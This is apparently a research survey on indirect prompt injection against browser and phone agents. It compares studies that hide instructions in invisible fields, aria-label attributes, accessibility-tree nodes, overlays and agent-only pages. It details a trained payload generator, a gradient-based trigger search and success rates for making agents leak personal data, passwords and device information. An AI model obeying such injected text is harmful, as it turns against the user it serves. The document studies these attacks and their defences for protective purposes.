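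Liao and colleagues then raised the opacity to 0.2, making the text faint but visible in the screenshot. The rate for the whole request rose to as much as 16% with GPT-4V, or roughly 28 of the 177 steps. It stayed at zero for the two LLaVA models, and the researchers attribute this to those models' poorer ability to read text in images and follow instructions. The first stage of SeeAct is in effect a screenshot agent, so this is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing one. The payload had no effect on that stage when it was only in the HTML, but GPT-4V sometimes followed it once it was visible in the screenshot.

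A second attack on the same agent shows that hidden text can still be a threat even if the agent decides what to do from the screenshot and uses the HTML only to find the right element.

### Instructions in an attribute that the browser doesn't draw

In *AdvAgent* (called AdvWeb in an earlier version), Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried to change the value that SeeAct types. In one example, the user asks for one share of Microsoft and the agent enters NVIDIA in the search box. In another, the user asks about the side effects of Tylenol and the agent looks up aspirin. Several members of the team also worked on the EIA study.

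The payload goes into an attribute such as `aria-label`, and the attacker may not change the rendered page at all. Xu and colleagues wrote this as a condition: the screenshot of the altered page must equal the screenshot of the original. The attacker can't see the model's internals but can watch what the agent does, and uses that to train a second model that writes payloads:

1. GPT-4 writes ten candidate payloads for each training task.
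2. The researchers run each one against the agent and record whether it worked.
3. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to imitate the successful payloads.
4. The same model then trains on pairs of successful and failed payloads, so that it learns the difference between them.

Adding the pairs in the last step raised the attacks' success rate against GPT-4V from 69.5%, with imitation alone, to 97.5%. Some pairs differed by a single word, and the agent obeyed only one version.

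Xu and colleagues used 440 Mind2Web tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, 240 for training and 200 for testing. They counted an attack at a given step as successful only if the agent performed the right operation on the right element with exactly the attacker's value.

| Attack on SeeAct | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads from the trained model | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Payloads adapted from InjecAgent, written by GPT-4 | 64.3% | 28.0% |
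| Payloads adapted from Agent-Attack, written by hand | 45.4% | 25.0% |

SeeAct's first stage saw an unaltered screenshot in these trials, as it had in the EIA study at zero opacity, yet the typed value changed. The second stage returns its own value, so a payload that reaches it can override the first stage's description. Training accounts for the size of the effect, but even handwritten payloads changed the value in 45.4% of trials with GPT-4V. The difference between the two studies more likely comes from the kind of change each attack required. Replacing one company with another leaves the agent doing the same sort of thing in the same box, whereas typing out the whole request is a different task from the one the first stage described. This is a guess, because neither study recorded how often the second stage departed from the description.

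Further tests showed which parts of the attack were fragile. Xu and colleagues took payloads that had worked on GPT-4V and changed one thing about each:

- **A different target.** After replacing the name of the company or medicine with another, 98.5% still worked. An attacker therefore doesn't have to train again for each new goal.
- **A different attribute.** With the payload in the element's `id`, 97.0% still worked.
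- **A different position.** With the payload before the expected element instead of after it, 71.0% worked on average, but only 26.0% on the finance tasks.
- **A different model.** On Gemini 1.5, only 18.0% worked.

The position result seems to contradict EIA, where the copy above the real field did best, but the attacks differ. EIA needs the agent to choose the copied field over the real one, while Xu and colleagues wanted the agent to select the real one. They had also trained their payloads in one position, so moving them anywhere else might have weakened the attack.

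The low transfer to Gemini means that the attacker needs to train the attack against the model the victim uses. Xu and colleagues trained attacks against two models, from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks almost always succeeded on both. The figures are for single steps, because web agents of the time completed few whole tasks, so the 97.5% doesn't measure how often a complete purchase would have gone wrong.

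### Triggers for an agent that reads the tree

SeeAct reads HTML alongside a screenshot, whereas the agent that Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked in *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reads only the accessibility tree. That agent was built with the open-source framework BrowserGym and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The payload, called a trigger, is a string of tokens rather than a persuasive sentence. A search algorithm tunes the tokens until the model replies with one chosen action.

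The algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's own weights. It estimates which replacements for each token would make the chosen reply more likely, tests a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. A trigger that works for only one request would be of little use, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Johnson and colleagues therefore searched for one trigger that worked across 25 different requests on the same site:

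```
find the trigger that minimises
  − Σ log P(chosen action | text before + trigger + text after)
summed over the 25 requests
```

They did this for five real sites: Chess.com, Google Translate, a brewery tour company, Norway's UN mission and a game about binary numbers. The chosen actions included clicking an advertisement, closing the tab and reporting that the task was impossible. They then tested each trigger with 200 requests on its own site, counting a trial as a success if the agent's reply made the software perform the chosen action. The lowest success rate was 83%, on the tour company's site. Some of the failures were on very specific requests, such as following the company on Twitter, for which one action was plainly correct.

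The search took several hours per trigger with standard settings, but less than an hour when it started from a string that already contained the chosen action.

Johnson and colleagues tested transfer between sites only for login pages. They copied the login pages of real forums and social networks, added a window simulating a malicious browser extension, and tuned one trigger on eight of the pages to make the agent send the username and password elsewhere. The attack obtained both on seven of the eight. On eleven pages not used in tuning, it obtained both on three and at least one on six. Some transfer clearly occurred, but the rate is almost unknown because, with so few pages, the 95% interval for three out of eleven is about 6% to 61%.

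The triggers didn't transfer to two other small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Johnson and colleagues note that earlier work achieved transfer by tuning on several models together. Each trigger also aims to produce an exact command, which can include the number the software gave to a page element. If the page changes and the numbering shifts, the same command might press a different element. The attack therefore shows what a text channel makes possible against a known open model, but the results don't indicate how well it would work against the large closed models that commercial agents use.

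### Would a screenshot agent have received the payload?

None of the three studies tested an agent that used only screenshots, but the rules for what each format includes are enough to answer most of the question. The table applies the W3C's accessibility tree rules to each way of hiding the payload.

| Payload | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA field at zero opacity | No | Yes | Yes |
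| EIA field at 0.2 opacity | Faintly | Yes | Yes |
| AdvAgent, in `aria-label` | No | Yes | Yes |
| AdvAgent, in `id` | No | Normally no | Yes |
| Trigger in transparent text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger in an element with `display:none` | No | Normally no | Yes |

A screenshot agent would have received only the faint version of EIA. The `id` variant would not have reached a tree-only agent, because an element's `id` is not one of the sources for its accessible name. Johnson and colleagues say that an attacker could hide the trigger with transparent text, in a URL or with the page's style rules, but a browser drops an element with `display:none` from the tree that their agent reads (last row). They appear to have tuned the triggers by inserting them directly into the prompt's description of the page, so the high rates don't show that every hiding method would get a trigger into the prompt.

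Hidden text in the page structure can still leave a visible trace in the screenshot. An element at zero opacity takes up space, and the automatic insertion in the EIA study sometimes left an odd white gap above a field. Liao and colleagues also showed versions of five pages that looked almost unchanged. Four needed only a well-chosen position for the injected element, and one needed manual adjustment. The SeeAct agent leaked the targeted personal detail on four of the five.

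Giving an agent only screenshots also doesn't protect it from every invisible element. A transparent element can still receive clicks, so an attacker who controls the page could lay one over a genuine button, and an agent that clicks by coordinates would click the transparent element instead. Attackers have long used this trick, called clickjacking, against people, who can't see the element either. It works without giving the model any instructions, and none of the three studies tested it.

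### Warnings and filters

Liao and colleagues tried three defensive system prompts on SeeAct with GPT-4V. Each warned about prompt injection and told the agent to base its decisions strictly on the screenshot. Attack success rates hardly changed for either the invisible or the faint fields. Liao and colleagues suggest that the injected guidance looked like normal help text and that the model has no clear idea of what belongs on a website. The instruction to rely on the screenshot was also hard to follow in the second stage, where the model has to choose from a text list of elements in which the genuine field and its copy look alike.

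The prompt defences in the AdvAgent study did little better. Xu and colleagues tried putting random characters around the user's request, warning about injection, and repeating the request after the page content. The attack's average success rate against Gemini 1.5 fell from 99.8% to between 88.8% and 89.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was on finance tasks, where the rate dropped to around 60%.

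VirusTotal, a service that checks pages for malware, flagged none of the EIA pages, presumably because the injected guidance is ordinary language, not code. Keyword filters also fail, because many legitimate forms contain similar phrases.

Software could instead remove elements that people can't see. Liao and colleagues point out that many legitimate elements start at zero opacity and fade in, so removing every invisible element would break some pages. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a prototype that runs in the browser and checks the computed style of text, mainly for low opacity and tiny fonts. It does not yet check for text that blends into its background. A style check like this could catch an invisible EIA form whose text contains the guidance. It would probably miss the AdvAgent payload, because only the `aria-label` is hidden and the field that carries it is fully visible.

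Dropping `aria-label` altogether would close that gap, but icons and unlabelled fields often have no other name. Liao and colleagues regard these labels as essential context for an agent navigating a page.

Training and monitoring seem to have helped more than any single filter. When Anthropic previewed its Claude for Chrome extension, it reported tests on four kinds of browser-specific attack, including hidden form fields in the DOM and injections through the URL and tab title, which an agent might read and a person would probably overlook. New defences reduced the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%, though the company did not say how many trials it ran. In a later post, Anthropic gave a rate of about 1% against an attacker that combines many known techniques, and warned that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". These figures come from the developer's own tests of a whole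 system of training, classifiers and other safeguards, so they don't show how hidden text would affect the same model without them.

### Text that is visible but easy to miss

A developer could respond by giving the agent only a screenshot. The agent would no longer see `aria-label` text or zero-opacity fields, so an attacker couldn't use them to reach it. But the attacker can still put text on the screen that the user doesn't notice.

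A person might spot the faint text in EIA in the middle of a form, but Liao and colleagues note that a user who never scrolls down won't see it at the bottom of a long page. Many users aren't watching the page. If a driver asks an agent to book a flight, the payload doesn't need to be hidden at all.

Shapira and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add visible content, such as a comment, a review, an advertisement or a shared document, and who knows nothing about the agent's internal state. They tried nine kinds of payload against Operator, Browser Use and two other agents, with goals such as switching on the user's camera or leaking passwords, and report success rates of 80% to 100%. They report that plain text works on agents that read the DOM, screenshots or both. Text inside an image can also reach agents that use screenshots.

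Attackers can also put instructions in a page's pixels. *WebInject*, by Wang, Bloch and colleagues, adds a calculated pattern to the pixels of a rendered page so that a screenshot agent performs an action the attacker chose. A person may see the pattern as noise and not recognise it as an instruction, which makes it roughly the counterpart of an `aria-label` in the tree. *MIRAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival visual attack, objects that WebInject covers the whole screen with noise that a user would easily notice. The *MIRAGE* patches blend into dark, busy images but can show up on plain, light backgrounds. Fooling a screenshot agent unobserved is therefore harder than writing in an attribute that never appears on screen, but not impossible.

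A site can show text to the agent alone. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a server that recognises AI agents and sends them a different page from the one people receive. Software that controls a browser often leaves recognisable signs, and some companies publish details that identify their agents. Zychlinski built a small test site with technical documentation that showed people the normal page and showed agents a request to authenticate with a secret stored on the user's computer. He tested it with Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but doesn't give the number of runs.

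That page could display the request openly, so hiding it in the page structure was unnecessary. An agent working from screenshots would also have received the request if served the same page, and the user would see it only by watching the agent's browser. Text that no person sees can therefore be present in every input format.

### Who can put hidden text in a page

Researchers disagree about how realistic these attacks are. Xu and colleagues call their threat model highly realistic, while *MIRAGE* calls the need to modify the DOM largely impractical. Both can be right about different attackers, because what an attacker can hide depends on which part of the page they control. The table gives the usual case.

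| Who | What they control | Can they hide text from people? |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | The whole page, and which version each visitor gets | Yes, by any method |
| Supplier of a script or library that the site loads | Usually the whole page once it is in the browser | Yes |
| Maker of a browser extension | The pages that the user lets it change | Yes |
| Advertiser | Their own ad, within the network's rules | Sometimes, for example in an image's alternative text |
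| Commenter or reviewer | Text, sometimes with links or images | Rarely, because most sites strip out markup |

EIA and AdvAgent both assume one of the scenarios in the first two rows. Either a dishonest developer adds the element during routine maintenance, or an honest one uses a contaminated library. Both papers cite the 2024 backdoor in xz, a widely used Linux library, as a precedent. It shows that attackers can get into trusted code, but it didn't involve a web page. The login attack by Johnson and colleagues assumes a malicious extension.

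An attacker whose script controls a page can already read whatever a visitor types into the genuine fields, with no AI agent involved. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary malicious code could steal the same personal details, so their 70% result adds little to what such an attacker could already do. An agent could also leak the user's whole request, which a human visitor never types into the page. The invisible attack failed to obtain it, and the faint version did so in at most 16% of steps.

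The AdvAgent example is less clear. A dishonest brokerage site could alter a customer's order on its own server, so it wouldn't need to trick the agent. Tricking the agent might still help the site, because its records would then show that the customer's own software had typed the order. Hidden text is most useful to a dishonest site owner when the agent can reach things that the site can't, such as the user's files, other open accounts or a password for another service. Zychlinski's test page contained a request for that kind of secret.

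Ordinary commenters, by contrast, gain a great deal if an agent obeys them, since they have no other access to the site's visitors, but they usually can't set an element's opacity or its `aria-label`. Johnson and colleagues list comment sections, profiles and forum posts among the places where a trigger could go, but a commenter who posted one would normally leave a line of gibberish that moderators could see as well as the agent. Persuasive visible text suits commenters better, and both Korgul and colleagues' benchmark of persuasive messages and the planted forum comments in RedTeamCUA rely on it.

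Advertisers have an intermediate level of control over the page. In AdInject, Wang and colleagues used only what an advertising network would deliver, and people could see the ad. Email is another intermediate case, because a sender can usually choose colours and font sizes, but the mail program may remove some of that styling. Site owners face the fewest obstacles, and some of them may not think of themselves as attackers. One of the triggers that Johnson and colleagues built made the agent refuse to play on Chess.com, which they suggest the site could use to stop people cheating. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found hidden instructions on live pages, so some people with that level of control already use it to target agents.

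## What happens on phones, where agents read the accessibility tree first?

Android builds an accessibility tree for the apps on the screen, and many phone agents rely mainly on that tree and use screenshots as a supplement, if at all. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in nine places that two such agents read. Also giving the agents screenshots made attacks through notifications and pop-up windows less successful, but it made almost no difference to attacks through text inside apps, and none to an instruction that only the tree contained. However, that instruction was in an app the researchers controlled, and Android gives outsiders few ways to put one in somebody else's app.

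### Nine places for a payload

Android's accessibility tree lists each element's text, position, possible actions and content description. The content description is a label that the app's developer writes for screen readers, and like `aria-label` on a web page, it doesn't have to appear on the screen.

The researchers tested two phone-agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on Samsung phones, each with two open-weight models, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. MobileRun has a direct mode, in which the agent goes straight from observation to action, and a reasoning mode, in which a manager plans and an executor acts. Each mode can run on the accessibility tree alone or on the tree plus a screenshot, which gives four set-ups. Mobile-Use divides the work among several specialised agents. It always receives both the tree and a screenshot but relies mainly on the tree.

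In eight of the nine places, the payload told the agent to open Android's settings, find the phone's build number (which identifies its software version) and include it in its answer, as a harmless stand-in for data theft. The ninth place was an app usage guide that MobileRun gives to its manager. That guide never passes through the screen or the tree, so attacks placed there can't show anything about input formats.

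Each combination of place, set-up and model had five trials, for a total of 340 on MobileRun and 80 on Mobile-Use. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's goal and the result appeared in its responses or logs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with MobileRun's four set-ups combined.

| Place of the payload | User's task | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
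|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Check notifications | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over Chrome | Check the weather in Chrome | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Chrome window during another app's task | Summarise a Telegram message | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden node in a test app | Summarise the app's content | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a web page | Summarise them | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
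| Calendar event | Summarise today's events | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | Summarise a grocery list | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact's notes field | Report the contact's details | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| MobileRun's guide to an app | Read the latest email | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Qwen was usually harder to fool than Gemma, but the framework also mattered. Qwen treated the build number as an item on the grocery list in 18 of 20 trials in MobileRun and in none of five in Mobile-Use. Screenshots can't explain that gap, because the attack worked in 8 of the 10 MobileRun trials that included one. Across the eight places tested in both frameworks, attacks on Gemma succeeded about equally often, 80% of the time in MobileRun and 75% in Mobile-Use.

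### What five trials can show

A rate from five trials is very imprecise. The calculation behind the upper bound for Saban's 140 runs, applied to five trials, gives these intervals:

| Successes in five trials | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% to 72% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |

In Mobile-Use, the hidden node succeeded in four of five trials with Gemma (80%) and two of five with Qwen (40%), so both results could easily come from the same true rate. Deivasigamani and colleagues call their rates descriptive, not precise estimates. They also warn that they could not always restore the phone fully between trials. The trials may therefore not be independent, because a Settings page left open by one might shorten the attacker's route in the next.

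### Adding a screenshot to the tree

MobileRun is the only framework in the study that ran both with and without screenshots. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages, which include the planning guide in reasoning mode. The intervals use the same approximation as the interval for the calendar attacks in TRAP and are probably too narrow for the same reason.

| Model and mode | Tree only | Tree and screenshot | Change in points (95% interval) |
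|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, direct | 85% (34 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) | +5 (−9 to +19) |
| Gemma, reasoning | 89% (40 of 45) | 62% (28 of 45) | −27 (−44 to −10) |
| Qwen, direct | 55% (22 of 40) | 43% (17 of 40) | −12.5 (−34 to +9) |
| Qwen, reasoning | 58% (26 of 45) | 51% (23 of 45) | −7 (−27 to +14) |

Only one of the four changes is clearly different from zero. A clearer pattern appears when the trials are split by the researchers' own categories, with both models and both modes combined and the planning guide left out:

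| Where the payload was | Tree only | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications and windows on top of apps | 33 of 60 (55%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Content of apps and web pages | 79 of 100 (79%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from notifications and overlays, which are windows drawn on top of an app, possibly because only the screenshot shows an overlay as a separate box, as with the kettle shop's fake notice. A test in *Hijacking JARVIS* gives this some support. A detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 98.3% of screenshots with a floating pop-up window, but only 37.9% of those where misleading text replaced part of the app's normal interface. It also flagged 10.3% of untouched screens.

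The size of the screenshot's benefit depends heavily on one condition, the same-app overlay tested on Gemma in reasoning mode. The attack succeeded in all five trials without a screenshot and in none with one. In four of the five trials with the screenshot, the payload still influenced the agent, which took up the instruction in its reasoning or plan but never acted on it.

### When the payload is in both inputs

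*Hijacking JARVIS*, the study that trained a model against matching payloads in both inputs, found the opposite effect. It put misleading text in parts of popular apps that third parties can control, such as posts and product descriptions, and tested three models on single steps with each kind of input. The table shows how often the models followed the misleading text.

| Model | Interface text only | Screenshot only | Both |
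|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

All three models were easiest to fool with both inputs and hardest to fool with text alone. The researchers suggest that models tend to accept visual information directly and that matching text then confirms it.

The models also did better on clean screens when they had a screenshot, but for the GPT models this did not make up for the extra successful attacks. Under attack, GPT-4o chose the correct action in 40.4% of cases with text alone and 32.6% with both inputs. Claude did about equally well either way (63.1% and 64.1%). The study used a different agent for each kind of input, so differences between the agents may also have affected these results.

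The two studies are compatible. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, the screenshot repeated a payload that looked like part of the app, and one wrong action counted as a successful attack. The attacks in MobileRun needed several steps, and the screenshot mainly helped agents resist payloads in a separate window or notification. For text inside apps, it neither helped nor clearly hurt. Gemma already fell for 43 of 50 of those attacks without the screenshot, so its failure rate could not have risen much.

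### The instruction that only the tree contained

In the hidden-node test, Deivasigamani and colleagues hid an instruction from the screenshot. Their test app, Paper Reviewer, displayed ordinary text but had one extra entry in its accessibility tree containing the instruction. The user asked the agent to open the app and summarise the information.

| Set-up | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, direct, tree only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
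| MobileRun, direct, with screenshot | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| MobileRun, reasoning, tree only | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MobileRun, reasoning, with screenshot | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mobile-Use, with screenshot | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials both with and without a screenshot. A sample this small could miss a difference of about 25 percentage points in either direction, but the results give no sign that the screenshot protected the agent. The lowest success rate, two of five trials for Qwen in Mobile-Use, makes the agent look safer than it was, because it took steps towards the attacker's goal in four of the five.

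The hidden node worked more often than the overlays, which carried nearly the same wording. In MobileRun, the overlay in the same app succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with Gemma and 4 of 20 with Qwen, against 19 and 13 for the hidden node. This doesn't mean that invisible text is more persuasive, because the overlays interrupted an unrelated task, while the hidden text was part of the content that the user had asked the agent to summarise. Attacks in notes and web pages that the user had asked about succeeded about as often as the hidden node. There was no control trial with the same node made visible.

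### Why the mismatch raised no alarm

An agent with both inputs could in principle have noticed an instruction in the tree that was missing from the screen. The researchers logged whether an agent adopted the instruction but didn't analyse whether any agent compared its inputs, so the explanations below are conjecture.

Both frameworks give the model the tree and the screenshot as two descriptions of the same screen, and the user's task doesn't require comparing them. In Mobile-Use, the screenshot only adds context to the tree. An agent that treats the tree as the more complete source has little reason to doubt an entry that is missing from the screenshot.

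Mismatches between the accessibility tree and the screenshot are also common in legitimate apps, because phone apps, like web pages, include text meant only for blind users. An agent that stopped at every mismatch would have trouble using ordinary apps. The model may also miss small text in an image, so it could assume that it had overlooked a line missing from the screenshot. The payload also included a claim that the task would count as failed without the build number, which gave the agent a reason to comply.

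Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest moving the comparison out of the model and into a separate consistency check, which they have not yet tested.

### What Android lets an attacker do

Android runs each app in a sandbox, which normally stops one app from changing another app's interface or reading its private data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mobile Probe* that this makes it largely infeasible for third parties without special privileges to add invisible elements or change the page structure, as attacks on web agents do. *Hijacking JARVIS* adds that usually only an app's developer could insert such elements, and that an app containing them would struggle to pass security reviews and would rarely be in use when an agent is working.

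The table combines these restrictions with the test results. The last column gives the usual case.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Where the agent finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a post, message or review | An ordinary account | Tree and screenshot |
| Notification | No special privilege, but space is short and the banner soon disappears | Tree and screenshot |
| Fake dialog inside an app | Control of that app, for example an unofficial repackaged copy | Tree and screenshot |
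| Hidden node | Control of that app | Tree only |
| Window over other apps | A permission that Android doesn't grant by default | Screenshot, and sometimes the tree |

The sandbox argument applies only to apps the attacker doesn't control. Jin and colleagues themselves treat the fake dialog as a realistic attack because a repackaged app can draw anything in its own window. The maker of that app could add a hidden node just as easily. The hidden-node result is realistic for an attacker who can persuade a user to install an app, but not for one who can only post a comment. Deivasigamani and colleagues didn't test hidden text on a web page, because their web payload was in the page's terms and conditions.

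The developer of such an app, like a dishonest site owner, gains most from what the agent can reach and the app can't. On a phone, that includes the user's other apps, which the agent can open with the user's permission. In the hidden-node trials, text in one app sent the agent to Android's settings to fetch something for the attacker, across the kind of boundary that the sandbox normally protects.

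Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, tested this attacker by altering apps before release, without knowing what users would later ask. For agents that read the tree, they added nearly invisible controls and put misleading warnings in the descriptions of genuine ones. Across 546 tasks, 13 apps, five agent frameworks and three models, agents running in the apps chose the attacker's decoy control in 67.2% of cases on average. This average can't be compared with the rates for the build number, because it includes agents that use screenshots and counts an attack as successful once the agent selects the decoy.

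### Screenshots can hide things too

A payload in the accessibility tree can't reach agents that use only screenshots. To attack these agents, Li and colleagues placed the decoy where the front camera covers part of the display, because a screenshot can include pixels that the camera hides from the user. They also wrote text in a colour very close to its background. None of the 186 people who answered a questionnaire based on screenshots reported noticing the text before being told where to look.

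Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, drew text over the whole screen at an opacity as low as 2%. Six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every opacity tested. The text was a harmless phrase, so the test didn't measure whether the models would obey injected instructions. The attack requires an installed malicious app with the overlay permission. *AgentRAE* (2026), which uses notifications to trigger behaviour planted in a screenshot agent's model, assumes that attackers can't inject pixels into Android's screenshots. The overlay test shows that this assumption fails once the user has granted the overlay permission.

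Overlays can also do the reverse of a hidden node and show text that is missing from the tree. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) describes text that is visible in the screenshot but has no entry in Android's list of interface elements, so an agent that reads only the tree would miss it.

A fake login screen fooled even an agent that received both screenshots and the list of interface elements. Zhang, Xie and colleagues built an app that covered the messaging app WeChat with a copy of its login page as soon as WeChat opened. The attack needed access to Android's accessibility service, which the user must switch on. All five agents typed the user's credentials into the copy in 20 of 20 trials. Four of them worked from screenshots, and the fifth, MobA, also received the list of interface elements.

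Jin and colleagues tested visible payloads on three agents that work from the rendered screen. Fixed templates adapted from earlier benchmarks succeeded in 6.8%, 8.0% and 34.5% of cases. When a program rewrote the text or dialog for up to 15 rounds in response to each agent's behaviour, the rates rose to 85–86%.

An attacker can change a screenshot after the phone has taken it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that four of their five agents saved each screenshot under a predictable name in shared storage before copying it to a computer. The file stayed there for 50 to 500 milliseconds, long enough for another app with storage permission to add an instruction that was never on the screen.

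## How often do real pages carry hidden instructions, and which formats pass them on?

Hidden instructions are rare on the public web, by the best count so far. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Most of this text was in parts of the page that browsers don't display. By a rough estimate, an agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive about a fifth of the instructions, and an agent that works from screenshots would receive very few. The team also tested four page formats and found that models obeyed the instructions most often in plain text, which keeps the words but drops the markup.

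### How the researchers searched

Their main source was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, because machine-learning detectors would have been too slow for that many pages. They took the phrases from research papers and industry reports, then generated variants by swapping words, for example "commands" for "instructions".

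The search found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The team grouped similar matches by their wording, surrounding text and place in the page, labelled whole groups where they could, and reviewed the remaining matches one by one. They counted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model and was not a quotation or an explanation, which left 12,075 (43%).

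They applied a looser rule to HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page itself. Any match there counted, because such a phrase has no ordinary reason to be in a header. The reasoning is plausible, but just over half of all confirmed instances were in headers and so were judged by this looser rule.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find internet-connected servers by scanning their addresses. The full set has 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The two engines returned only pages that contained one of the phrases, so this part of the data can't show how common the practice is.

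The number of instances also overstates the number of people involved. 54 wordings account for 95% of the instances. The most common wording, which asks the model for random numbers, appears 3,504 times, and two hosts (roughly, two websites) published 1,463 requests for a story. In Common Crawl, the instructions came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. They tend to last. About 66% of the archived copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

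### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. Searching for known phrases misses text in other languages, disguised wording and words inside images. Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login and under-represents social media feeds. A Google survey of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month left out social media as well, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

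Many attacks that worked in the laboratory would not have matched, because their wording was either ordinary (EIA and AdInject) or mostly gibberish (Johnson and colleagues' triggers). Pop-ups that a script adds after the page loads would usually be missing too, because Common Crawl stores what the server sent.

The study also found that 99% of the instances try to replace the model's task outright, but the researchers searched largely for phrases that do exactly that. A phrase search can miss persuasive or misleading text, which could be much more common than the data suggest.

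### Who writes the instructions, and why

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instances in Common Crawl, which fits their greater control over the page. Another 17.6% came from third parties whose content a site hosts, such as job advertisers, and 1.8% came from users, through comments and similar posts. User posts make up a larger share when counted by host, accounting for 81 of the 285 affected hosts.

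Few of the writers were trying to take control of an agent. The researchers gave each instance one or more purposes:

| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by asking for endless nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
| Expose bots, for example by asking for a telltale phrase in a job application | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
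| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The 13 attempts at data theft came from 10 hosts. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers that collect pages in bulk, and in many cases the writer was trying to protect a site from them.

### Text in places the browser never draws

About 70% of the instances (10,779) were in places that browsers do not render. The table applies each format's rules to the places where the researchers found instructions. Its last two columns are inferences from those rules, because the researchers did not check which instructions appear in a browser's accessibility tree.

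| Place | Instances | In the HTML text? | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No | No |
| Structured data | 1,996 | Yes | No |
| Comments in the code | 675 | Yes | No |
| Page metadata | 221 | Yes | Normally no |
| HTML elements and their attributes | 4,608 | Yes | Depends on the element |

Structured data is a machine-readable summary of a page for search engines, usually written as a block of JSON. The headers were mostly non-standard ones such as `X-AI` and `X-LLM`, and only software that reads the server's full response would receive them. The largest group of instructions on the web therefore doesn't reach agents that read the accessibility tree, the DOM or screenshots.

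### Which hiding techniques get past the tree

To check whether a person could see the text of the 4,608 instances in HTML elements, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026. The text was visible in 236 cases, or 8% of those they could check, and hidden in 2,703. In another 1,583 cases the text was no longer on the page, and in 86 the page did not load.

The next table compares the hiding techniques with W3C's rules for the accessibility tree. The last column is again an inference from the specifications; the researchers did not measure it.

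| Technique | Instances | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast with the background | 2,397 | Stays |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 | Stays |
| Outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 | Stays, unless the agent's software trims the tree to the window |
| Font of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | Stays |
| Element at most 1 pixel wide or high | 851 | Normally stays |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | Dropped, unless it names a visible element |
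| Clipped by a style rule | 108 | Stays |
| Placed behind the page's other layers | 29 | Stays |
| Zero opacity | 20 | Stays under W3C's rules |
| Moved far off screen | 20 | Stays |

The counts overlap because one element often uses several techniques. They sum to 8,726 for 2,703 hidden instances, or about three techniques each. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text under another element. A browser would normally keep such text in the accessibility tree.

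Only 281 of the hidden instances, about a tenth, used styles that require browsers to leave the element out of the accessibility tree. Whether zero-opacity elements reach the tree is less certain than it appears in the table. Chrome sometimes leaves out "invisible" elements, and Chromium's note *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* gives a fully transparent element as an example of one. This affects only 20 instances here, but it matters more for the laboratory attacks that relied on zero opacity.

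The researchers probably counted some readable text as hidden. They treated text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility guideline for ordinary text. Mid-grey letters (`#777777`) on a white page have a ratio of about 4.48, so they would count as hidden although most people can read them. Text "outside the visible part of the page" may have been further down, where a user could scroll to it. The true number of visible instances is therefore probably higher than 236.

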